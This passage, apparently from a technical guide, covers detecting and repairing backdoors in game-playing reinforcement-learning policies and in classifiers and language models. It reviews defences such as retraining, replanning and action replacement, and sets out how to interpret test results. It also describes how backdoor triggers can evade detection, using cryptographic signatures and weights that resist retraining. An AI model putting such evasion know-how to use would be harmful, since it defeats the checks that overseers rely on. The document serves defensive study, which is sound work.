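Another 500 passes changed the win rates by no more than about one percentage point. Wang and colleagues suspect that the humanoid in Run to Goal got worse because it overfitted to the 1,000 games. Overfitting should also have hurt its ordinary play, but they don't report win rates without the trigger after the extra training.

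*BehaviorGuard* reports win rates with and without the trigger for a similar repair, retraining BACKDOORL policies with PPO. In You Shall Not Pass, the triggered win rate rose from 18.3% to 27.7%, but the untriggered one fell from 48.7% to 37.3%. The gap between the two shrank by 20.8 points, but more than half of that came from the policy getting worse at ordinary play. The repair worked better in Ants, where the triggered win rate rose from 18.8% to 37.4% and the untriggered one fell by only one point.

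The LSTM policy for Surround was one of those that had learned a backdoor from a malicious partner. Liu and colleagues retrained it against only normal opponents.

| Extra training steps | Trigger success rate | Return without the trigger | Return at 5% trigger proportion | Return at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2% | 9.0 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| 64,000 | 78.5% | 9.5 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| 102,400 | 69.7% | 9.5 | 8.3 | 2.3 |
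| 128,000 | 69.5% | 9.4 | 8.7 | 3.1 |

The success rate had almost stopped falling by the end, but the 128,000 steps of extra training amounted to only roughly 100 matches, based on the average of 1,241 steps for clean training matches in Surround in the team's tests with convolutional policies. The result shows that a short period of normal play is not enough, but it does not show what a much longer one would do.

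Both teams blame the rarity of the trigger in normal games, which gives fine-tuning few chances to penalise the response. Liu and colleagues compare fine-tuning to having the malicious partner inject the trigger less often, and point out that their attack works even at low rates. The comparison is imperfect because a malicious partner rewards the response even if it rarely performs the trigger, while a normal opponent exploits that response. Opponents that often pause or make odd movements should therefore correct the policy faster than polished ones, though neither team tested this.

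Accidental triggers are a risk here too. If the suspect policy played the recorded games, an opponent may have triggered the backdoor by chance, and a network trained to copy those games could learn the backdoor behaviour.

### Retraining on found triggers

A developer who has found a working trigger can put it into the training games deliberately. Guo and colleagues do this with the pseudo-triggers that PolicyCleanse finds:

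1. Perform the pseudo-triggers against the policy and record how it fails.
2. Replace the policy's action at each recorded step with a better one.
3. Mix the corrected recordings with normal games, which the policy produces by playing against itself.
4. Retrain the policy to copy the mixture.

The better action at step *n* is the first action of the sequence that maximises

Σ γᵗ *R*(*s*⁽ᵗ⁾, *a*⁽ᵗ⁾), summed from *t* = *n* onwards,

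starting from the recorded state. Guo and colleagues find it by reinforcement learning. A humanoid that fell over after the trigger might, for example, now have a recording in which it keeps running. A developer with a trustworthy second policy can skip this search and ask that policy what it would do in each recorded state.

The method needs many normal games but comparatively few pseudo-triggers. Guo and colleagues used 100,000 normal games for each humanoid game, and about 1,500 pseudo-triggers were enough for the best result. For ants they used 10,000 normal games, and performance declined with more than 1,000 pseudo-triggers. Perhaps some of the corrected actions were still poor, and training on more of them made the ant play worse. These figures come from one randomly chosen policy, with results averaged over ten runs.

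With equal amounts of data, unlearning beat Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning in all four games, by at least three percentage points. Guo and colleagues plot the win rates for each game but don't give the numbers. They report that unlearning improved greatly on the unrepaired policy in Run to Goal with ants and in You Shall Not Pass, though fine-tuning also helped a lot in those two games.

In Chen and colleagues' rerun, unlearning raised the humanoid's win rate against triggers in Run to Goal from 34.7% to 39.7%, compared with 47.0% for a benign policy. The rerun probably understates the method because it used only 50,000 state-action pairs. Guo and colleagues used 100,000 normal games, which would have contained four million pairs even if each game lasted just 40 steps.

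Two other methods reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the network. During retraining, BIRD (Xuan Chen and colleagues, 2023) suppresses the neurons most sensitive to the trigger. SHINE (Yuan and colleagues, 2024) retrains the policy to ignore the reconstructed trigger. In *BehaviorGuard*'s timing tests on Atari games, BIRD took about an hour and 20 minutes to repair a policy, and SHINE took about six and three-quarter hours.

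The evidence on SHINE conflicts. Chen and colleagues ran its official code on Atari games, matched the share of observations containing the trigger, tuned the settings and exchanged emails with SHINE's first author, but could not reproduce the published improvements. *BehaviorGuard*, however, reports that SHINE raised a backdoored policy's Breakout score with the trigger present from 33.1 to 570.9, above the 445.3 that the unrepaired policy scored without the trigger. A developer considering SHINE should first test it on a policy with a known backdoor.

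### Replanning during play

A developer who can't change the weights can use a simulator to look for better actions while the game is running. Chen and colleagues do this with the triggers that Plan2Cleanse has already found. At each step, the program checks whether the opponent's action is closer to a known trigger action than to the other actions the search tried. If so, it does the following:

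1. Simulate the next few steps with the policy's own actions.
2. Repeat the simulation up to 500 times in all, adding small random changes to the policy's first few actions.
3. Take the first action from the simulation with the highest return, and play it in the real game.

The simulations also need an assumption about how the opponent will play, and the planner can be wrong about that.

In Run to Goal, the humanoid with replanning won 53.3% of its matches against triggers, compared with 34.7% for the undefended policy and 47.0% for the benign policy. Chen and colleagues conclude that replanning removes the backdoor's effects and also stabilises the humanoid's movements.

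The undefended policy was 12.3 points behind the benign one, but replanning added 18.6 points, so at least 6.3 of those points must have come from something other than undoing the backdoor. The obvious source is the planner itself, since choosing the best of 500 simulated futures should help almost any policy. Chen and colleagues don't report how the benign policy does with the same planner, so nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from undoing the backdoor. Replanning also leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so the backdoor is still there if the planner is switched off.

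With ants, replanning won 31.3% of matches, compared with 40.3% for unlearning. Chen and colleagues suggest that the trigger's effects are subtler and more spread out in that game. The short planning horizon may also matter, because BACKDOORL's ants took more than 220 steps to lose on average, while the planner looked only four or five steps ahead.

The planner also cannot stop the policy from observing the trigger. An LSTM may store a trace of the opponent's behaviour whichever action the planner substitutes, so when the opponent returns to normal play, the planner returns control to a policy that may still be triggered. The planner can only choose among small variations on the action the policy would have taken, and a humanoid that has already begun to fall may have no good action among them.

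Each replanned decision in the robot games takes about 2,000 simulated steps (500 simulations of four steps each). Chen and colleagues give no running times for these games. In their simulated phone network, a decision takes only 50 simulated steps and about 26 milliseconds, which is within the controller's real-time limits. Replanning kept the average data rate in that network above 11.5 GB/s, close to the benign controller's 12.1 GB/s, even for the controllers that responded to the trigger less often.

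### Replacing the policy's actions

A developer with a trustworthy second policy that plays equally well should use it instead. If the second policy is weaker, or needs too much compute to run all the time, it could take over only when a detector raises an alarm.

*BehaviorGuard* uses a simpler substitute, a list of the most common action at each time step of clean play. Once the policy's drift score has been unusually high for five steps in a row, the program starts replacing the policy's actions with those on the list, each with a probability of one half. The table compares this method with BIRD and SHINE on BACKDOORL policies. Each cell gives the win rate with the trigger, then without it.

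| Defence | You Shall Not Pass | Sumo (humanoids) | Run to Goal (ants) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% / 48.7% | 15.9% / 33.0% | 18.8% / 49.9% |
| BIRD | 43.6% / 44.1% | 29.3% / 31.3% | 42.4% / 44.4% |
| SHINE | 47.2% / 48.4% | 35.8% / 37.2% | 45.2% / 50.8% |
| Action replacement | 47.8% / 51.0% | 36.6% / 33.3% | 49.7% / 49.4% |

Action replacement restored essentially all of the lost wins without hurting normal play. The researchers write that SHINE struggles with the long triggers in these games, but in their results it was less than one point behind in two of the three games and 4.5 points behind in the one with ants.

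The success of action replacement is surprising, because the list of actions doesn't depend on the state of the game. The action for step 30, for example, is the same whether the humanoid is upright or stumbling, and wherever its opponent is. A humanoid has to keep adjusting its balance, so taking half its actions from a fixed list ought to make it fall. The paper doesn't explain why the method works, and how it handles continuous actions is as unclear here as it is for the drift score. Anyone who wants to rely on these results should reproduce them first.

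The method also depends heavily on its detector. When the researchers removed the density change rate, the measure they added for competitive games, win rates when the backdoor was triggered reached only 34.0% in You Shall Not Pass, 26.0% in Sumo and 36.0% in Run to Goal.

Brief responses are harder to override. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained through a malicious partner respond for only four steps, and action replacement starts only after five unusual steps. Unless the drift score is already high during the trigger, the response ends before the program intervenes. A shorter wait would help but would also cause more interventions in normal games.

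### Testing the policy again

After a repair, the developer should replay the triggers that worked before. If the developer used the same triggers for retraining, passing this test is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone, because the policy may have learned to ignore only those triggers and close variations. The developer should therefore keep some of the known triggers out of the retraining data and use them only for testing.

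The developer should also run a new search against the repaired policy, with new random seeds, because repair can remove a network's response to some pseudo-triggers but not others. Guo and colleagues measured their repaired policies' win rates against an opponent that performed the original trigger, but don't report searching those policies again. Wang and colleagues, whose work came before the search methods, don't report searching their repaired policies either.

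The new search needs more seeds than the first one, because any remaining triggers are probably harder to find. Suppose the first search succeeded on 60% of seeds, so five seeds gave a 99% chance of finding a trigger. If the repair reduces that rate to 6% without removing the backdoor, five seeds give only a 27% chance. Reaching 99% again would take 75 seeds, assuming the seeds are independent.

The tests should measure how often the policy responds to the trigger as well as how much return it loses. After Liu and colleagues' longest fine-tuning run, the policy still responded to 69.5% of triggers. An opponent that spent 5% of its steps on the trigger lowered the policy's return only from 9.4 to 8.7, so the policy would look almost repaired if judged by return alone.

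The repaired policy should be tested separately in ordinary play, against opponents of different strengths and styles. With 1,000 matches before the repair and 1,000 after, a drop in the win rate of less than about 4.5 percentage points could easily be chance. Detecting smaller drops reliably requires more matches.

The developer should again use a benign policy as a control, giving it the same extra training or planner and testing it against the same triggers. If it improves as much as the suspect policy, the "repair" is mostly a general gain in playing strength. For a planner, the developer should also measure the suspect policy's win rate in normal games with the planner on throughout. If the trigger lowers that win rate by much more than it lowers the benign policy's, the backdoor is still having an effect.

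When the developer overrides actions instead of retraining, the new search has to run against the complete system, including the detector and the planner. An attacker will face that system, and may find a trigger that the planner does not recognise as dangerous. The search can take a lot of computation. In the humanoid game, running the planner at every step of 1,000 ten-step episodes would require 20 million extra simulated steps per seed.

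## What a test result proves

Developers accept or reject a policy based on tests, but they can easily misread the results. A search may make the policy fail through an ordinary weakness that nobody planted, or it may find nothing because it could not reach a backdoor that the policy does have.

### Failures that nobody planted

Gleave and colleagues showed in 2019 that a blocker lying on the ground could beat a well-trained runner that had no backdoor. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested whether stronger players are also vulnerable, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained adversarial policies with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. These policies, which lose to human amateurs, won more than 99% of games when KataGo played without search, and more than 97% when it searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

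The cyclic attack, the best-known attack on the Go program KataGo, makes KataGo misjudge the safety of a group of stones that forms a closed loop, which the adversary then captures. The attack also beats other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts can copy it. This would look much like a backdoor to someone testing for one, because the program plays superbly against normal opponents and loses when an opponent does something legal but odd.

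The weakness is also hard to remove. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's official training already included one of them, starting a small share of practice games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but after the researchers trained that adversary further, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence, it won 92% of games. Another adversary learned an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for nothing. The second defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a different type, a vision transformer, and did not stop the cyclic attack either. The third, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, also failed, and is discussed below because its failure affects how to interpret null results.

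Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against copies of itself. If so, a replacement policy trained the same way may share the weakness, whereas a planted reaction should disappear if the developer changes supplier. The origin of a failure therefore matters when a developer chooses a replacement or accuses a supplier, but much less when deciding whether to use the policy, since an opponent can exploit either kind.

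### Separating a planted reaction from an ordinary weakness

The best control is to play the same sequence of opponent actions against several benign policies, preferably with the same type of network and training method as the suspect. This control would show that the cyclic attack exploits an ordinary weakness, because other Go programs lose to it too. If only the suspect fails, a backdoor becomes more likely, but the sequence could still exploit a quirk of that one network. The checker should also run a full search against each benign policy. If most of them have some weakness that the others don't share, finding one in the suspect is only weak evidence of a backdoor.

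Replaying the sequence on new random seeds and from new starting positions shows whether the original failure was luck. The benign policies should play from the same seeds and positions, so that each pair of games differs only in the policy. Replay alone can't show that someone planted the weakness, since the cyclic attack also works repeatedly and exploits a weakness that nobody planted.

A sharp switch in behaviour is further evidence of a backdoor. A BACKDOORL policy should keep losing after the opponent returns to normal play, while a policy that was only under pressure may recover. The checker can also shorten the sequence one step at a time and look for a length at which failures suddenly become common.

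The comparison with benign policies should count for more than the pattern of failure, because some backdoors don't produce a sharp switch in behaviour and some ordinary weaknesses do. Wang and colleagues' ant lost more often as the trigger got longer, with no obvious threshold. The policies that Liu and colleagues attacked learned a response that lasts only four steps. KataGo has no known backdoor, yet it plays at a superhuman level until it blunders.

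### Controls in the published tests

Wang and colleagues left out the main control, since their benign policies never faced the trigger. Suppose a benign policy wins *b*% of its matches in You Shall Not Pass when its opponent performs the trigger. The benign policy won 49.5% against a normal opponent, and the trigger cost the backdoored policy 32.9 percentage points. The part of that drop due to the backdoor is therefore

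32.9 − (49.5 − *b*).

If *b* is 40, the backdoor accounts for 23.4 points. If *b* is 60, it accounts for 43.4, because the backdoored policy did worse against an opponent that should have been easier to beat. The second case seems more likely, since standing still ought to be a handicap. The published drop may well understate the backdoor's effect. Another 1,000 matches per game would have settled the question. Liu and colleagues did run this control in Pong, and idling did not hurt their clean policy.

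Guo and colleagues promise "empirical studies" in their appendix to show that pseudo-triggers are not a universal adversarial policy, meaning behaviour that would defeat even policies without a backdoor. The appendix contains no new experiment on this point and relies on two results from the main paper. PolicyCleanse found no triggers in benign policies, and in a t-SNE plot, which places similar data points close together, most pseudo-triggers lie near the real trigger and away from normal actions.

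The plot is weak evidence because an adversarial policy's actions can also look nothing like normal play, as with the blocker on the ground. A direct test would perform the pseudo-triggers found in backdoored policies against benign policies. The team already had both kinds of policy, so this would have taken fairly little work.

The absence of false alarms is better evidence, but 50 benign policies per game is a small sample. If a search wrongly flags a share *f* of benign policies, the chance that it flags none of 50 is (1 − *f*)⁵⁰. This is 5% when *f* is 5.8%, so the result shows with 95% confidence only that *f* is below 5.8%. If 1% of downloaded policies have a backdoor and the search always finds it, then with *f* at 5.8%, only about 15% of flagged policies would be backdoored. Pooling the four games lowers the limit on *f* to 1.5%, which raises that share to about 40%. The actual false-alarm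 rate may be much lower, but a checker can't assume that it is.

Chen and colleagues ran their full search on benign policies in every environment and found no valid triggers. They don't say how many benign policies they tested. If they tested only one per environment, the result is weak evidence of how often the search would flag other benign policies.

The results table also has a row labelled "Normal Agent", with a detection rate of zero throughout. Despite the label, this row is for the backdoored policy playing without the trigger, not a benign policy. It shows that the backdoored policy does not fail on its own, so the failures in the other rows depend on what the opponent did. It does not show that a benign policy would have survived the same opponent.

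### What a search that finds nothing rules out

Suppose a policy plays 1,000 games without a failure. "Failure" here has to mean something that a sound policy practically never does, such as collapsing with no opponent nearby. Losing a match doesn't count, because a good humanoid loses about half of its matches. If the true failure rate is *p* and the games are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is

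(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰.

This equals 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the checker can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. For other large numbers of games, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of games.

The limit applies only to the opponents in the test. If those opponents perform the trigger in one game out of 10,000, a policy that responds to it every time still has a 90% chance of passing, even though an attacker can perform the trigger in every game.

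This gap has appeared in Go. As one defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, an adversary learned to beat KataGo, and KataGo then learned to beat the adversary. The final version lost only a few percent of its games against these adversaries. However, a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended KataGo, won 81% of its games when KataGo searched enough to play at a superhuman level.

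Some of the intermediate versions had looked safer than they were. In three of the nine rounds, the newest adversary did poorly against the version it was supposed to beat, but the last adversary could beat all of those versions. The researchers concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. A learned search that finds nothing may likewise have failed to learn. The search's budget also matters, and can usefully be stated as a share of the computation used to train the policy. A search that used a thousandth of that computation would be far smaller than the successful attacks on Go programs.

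When the opponent has a fixed list of actions, the checker can calculate how many sequences a search covers. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so there are up to 18⁴ = 104,976 four-step sequences. The figures in the table rest on three assumptions: the opponent chooses every action at random, only the exact trigger works, and each run of consecutive steps is a separate attempt.

| Trigger length | Possible sequences | Expected hits in a million attempts | Chance of at least one hit | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
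|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | 104,976 | 9.5 | 99.99% | 314,000 |
| 5 steps | 1.9 million | 0.53 | 41% | 5.7 million |
| 6 steps | 34 million | 0.03 | 3% | 102 million |
| 8 steps | 11 billion | 0.00009 | 0.009% | 33 billion |

A million attempts would take about 835 full-length Boxing matches. That many attempts would almost certainly include any given four-step trigger but miss any given eight-step one. The chance of finding a trigger is higher if the policy also responds to sequences close to it, as trained networks often do.

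A tester can perform the trigger without detecting the backdoor. If the policy responds 35% of the time, as one of Liu and colleagues' Boxing policies did, performing the trigger nine or ten times would produce about three responses. Their Surround policy idled for four steps in 0.7% of play without the trigger. At that rate, a million attempts would contain about 7,000 such pauses, so nobody would notice three more.

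The checker therefore has to repeat each sequence, as in the test suggested earlier for Pong. With 100 repetitions, a trigger that works 35% of the time would produce about 35 responses, while an ordinary sequence would produce about one. Testing every four-step sequence this way takes 10.5 million trials, so it makes sense to start with simple patterns. Holding each of the 18 actions, including idling, for each duration from 1 to 30 steps gives only 540 sequences, or 54,000 trials.

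No such count exists for the robot games, where joint movements are continuous. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tree search can miss rare triggers, and suggest repeating the search with more random seeds.

### Triggers that no efficient test can find

An attacker can make a trigger too long and strict to find by trial and error. There are about 5 × 10³⁷ possible sequences of 30 actions. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a stronger result for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

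The construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the secret key. The attacker adds a signature checker to an honest classifier. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the modified classifier produces the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise it works normally. The attacker can activate the backdoor on any input by changing it slightly so that it contains a valid signature.

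The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. If it holds, no efficient test that only submits inputs and reads outputs can distinguish the backdoored classifier from the honest one. An efficient test is one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the security key.

Even someone who can read the whole network can't feasibly find an input on which the two classifiers differ, but they might notice the signature checker. Goldwasser and colleagues also hide backdoors from full inspection, but only in certain networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights, and under more specific assumptions about hard mathematical problems.

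These theorems do not cover games. Their definitions concern a model that receives one input, which the attacker alters slightly. A game policy receives a series of observations that depend partly on its own actions, and an opponent can influence them only through legal moves.

A similar backdoor in a game still seems possible. One action out of 18 carries about 4.2 bits of information, so an opponent could send a 512-bit signature, a common size, in 123 steps, or about a tenth of a Boxing match. The policy would have to identify every action correctly from the screen. At 99.5% accuracy per action, it would get the whole signature right only 54% of the time, so the attacker would need error correction. The opponent's moves would also look random during those steps, and it could lose points as a result. The theorems don't show that such an attack would work, but a checker can't rule it out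 by playing against the policy.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identifies a limit on how an attacker could plant such a trigger. If the rule that defines the trigger reaches the network only through the labels on poisoned training examples, training has to learn the rule from those examples. A defender with equally many labelled examples could then learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker could plant an easily learned secret rule, and the defender could recover it. With a cryptographically hard rule, neither did better than chance.

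BACKDOORL resembles this setting because the network learns the trigger from recorded actions. The theorem covers single inputs, not whole matches, so it applies only by analogy. It suggests that a supplier who wanted a signature-based trigger would have to build it into the weights directly. The theorem does not help a checker find a first trigger, since it assumes the defender already has representative examples.

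*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) analyses a backdoor that an attacker adds by directly editing the weights along a path through a policy's network. On clean inputs, the backdoored policy has the same expected return as the original policy would have with the neurons on that path removed. The smaller the weights on the path, the harder it is to detect the backdoor from scores on clean inputs.

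Further training might not remove a backdoor built into the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to modify any network so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes its weights. A developer who tried to retrain such a network would at least notice that the weights were not changing.

### Measuring the search with planted backdoors

To measure how well a search works, the checker can plant backdoors in similar policies and count how many the search finds. A colleague should choose the triggers, keep them secret, and mix the backdoored policies with benign ones. If the search finds all of 20 planted backdoors, its hit rate for backdoors of that kind is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. If only 10 are planted and it finds them all, the lower bound is 74%.

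Planting a backdoor may not take much poisoned data. When Liu and colleagues used the BACKDOORL method in Boxing, only 3% of the recordings were related to the backdoor, and the policy responded to 93.6% of triggers. The test set should include long triggers, strict triggers and mild responses.

The hit rate determines how reassuring a null result is. Suppose a checker initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 5%, and the search never flags benign policies. If a search with an 86% hit rate finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.7%. With a 20% hit rate, the chance falls only to 4%.

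Published hit rates may not hold for larger models. Guo and colleagues tested PolicyCleanse on LSTMs with two layers of 128 neurons each. A much larger network might learn a stricter trigger, or one that depends on more of the match. Someone checking a game-playing language model should therefore plant test backdoors in a model of similar size.

### Wording the report

A report on a Boxing policy could read as follows. The numbers are invented.

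> Before testing, we defined a failure as losing 20 points within 100 steps. The policy had no failures in 1,000 games against the ten opponents listed in the appendix, so its failure rate against this mix of opponents is below 0.3% (95% confidence). We then performed every four-step action sequence 100 times, starting from several stages of the match, and compared the policy's next actions with its normal play. We also ran a tree search on sequences of 5 to 20 steps, using 1,000 episodes on each of 40 seeds. We found no sequence that affected this policy more than it affected five benign policies of the same design. With the same settings, we found 18 of 20 backdoors that a colleague had planted with triggers of 4 to 20 steps, so the hit rate for such backdoors is at least 72% (95% confidence). We flagged none of 20 other benign policies, so the false-alarm rate is below 14%. We did not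 test triggers longer than 20 steps, and our search could easily miss a strict trigger longer than four steps.

The report should also identify the exact version of the policy, for example by a cryptographic hash of its file, because any later training could add a backdoor. It should not call the policy "free of backdoors", because no amount of play can establish that.

If the search finds a failure, the report should give the sequence and the failure rates for both the suspect and the benign policies. For example, the suspect might fail in 83 of 100 replays and the benign policies in 2 of 500. Those figures justify rejecting the policy. To claim that someone planted the reaction, the checker would also need evidence from the training process, such as poisoned recordings or a training partner programmed to lose on purpose.
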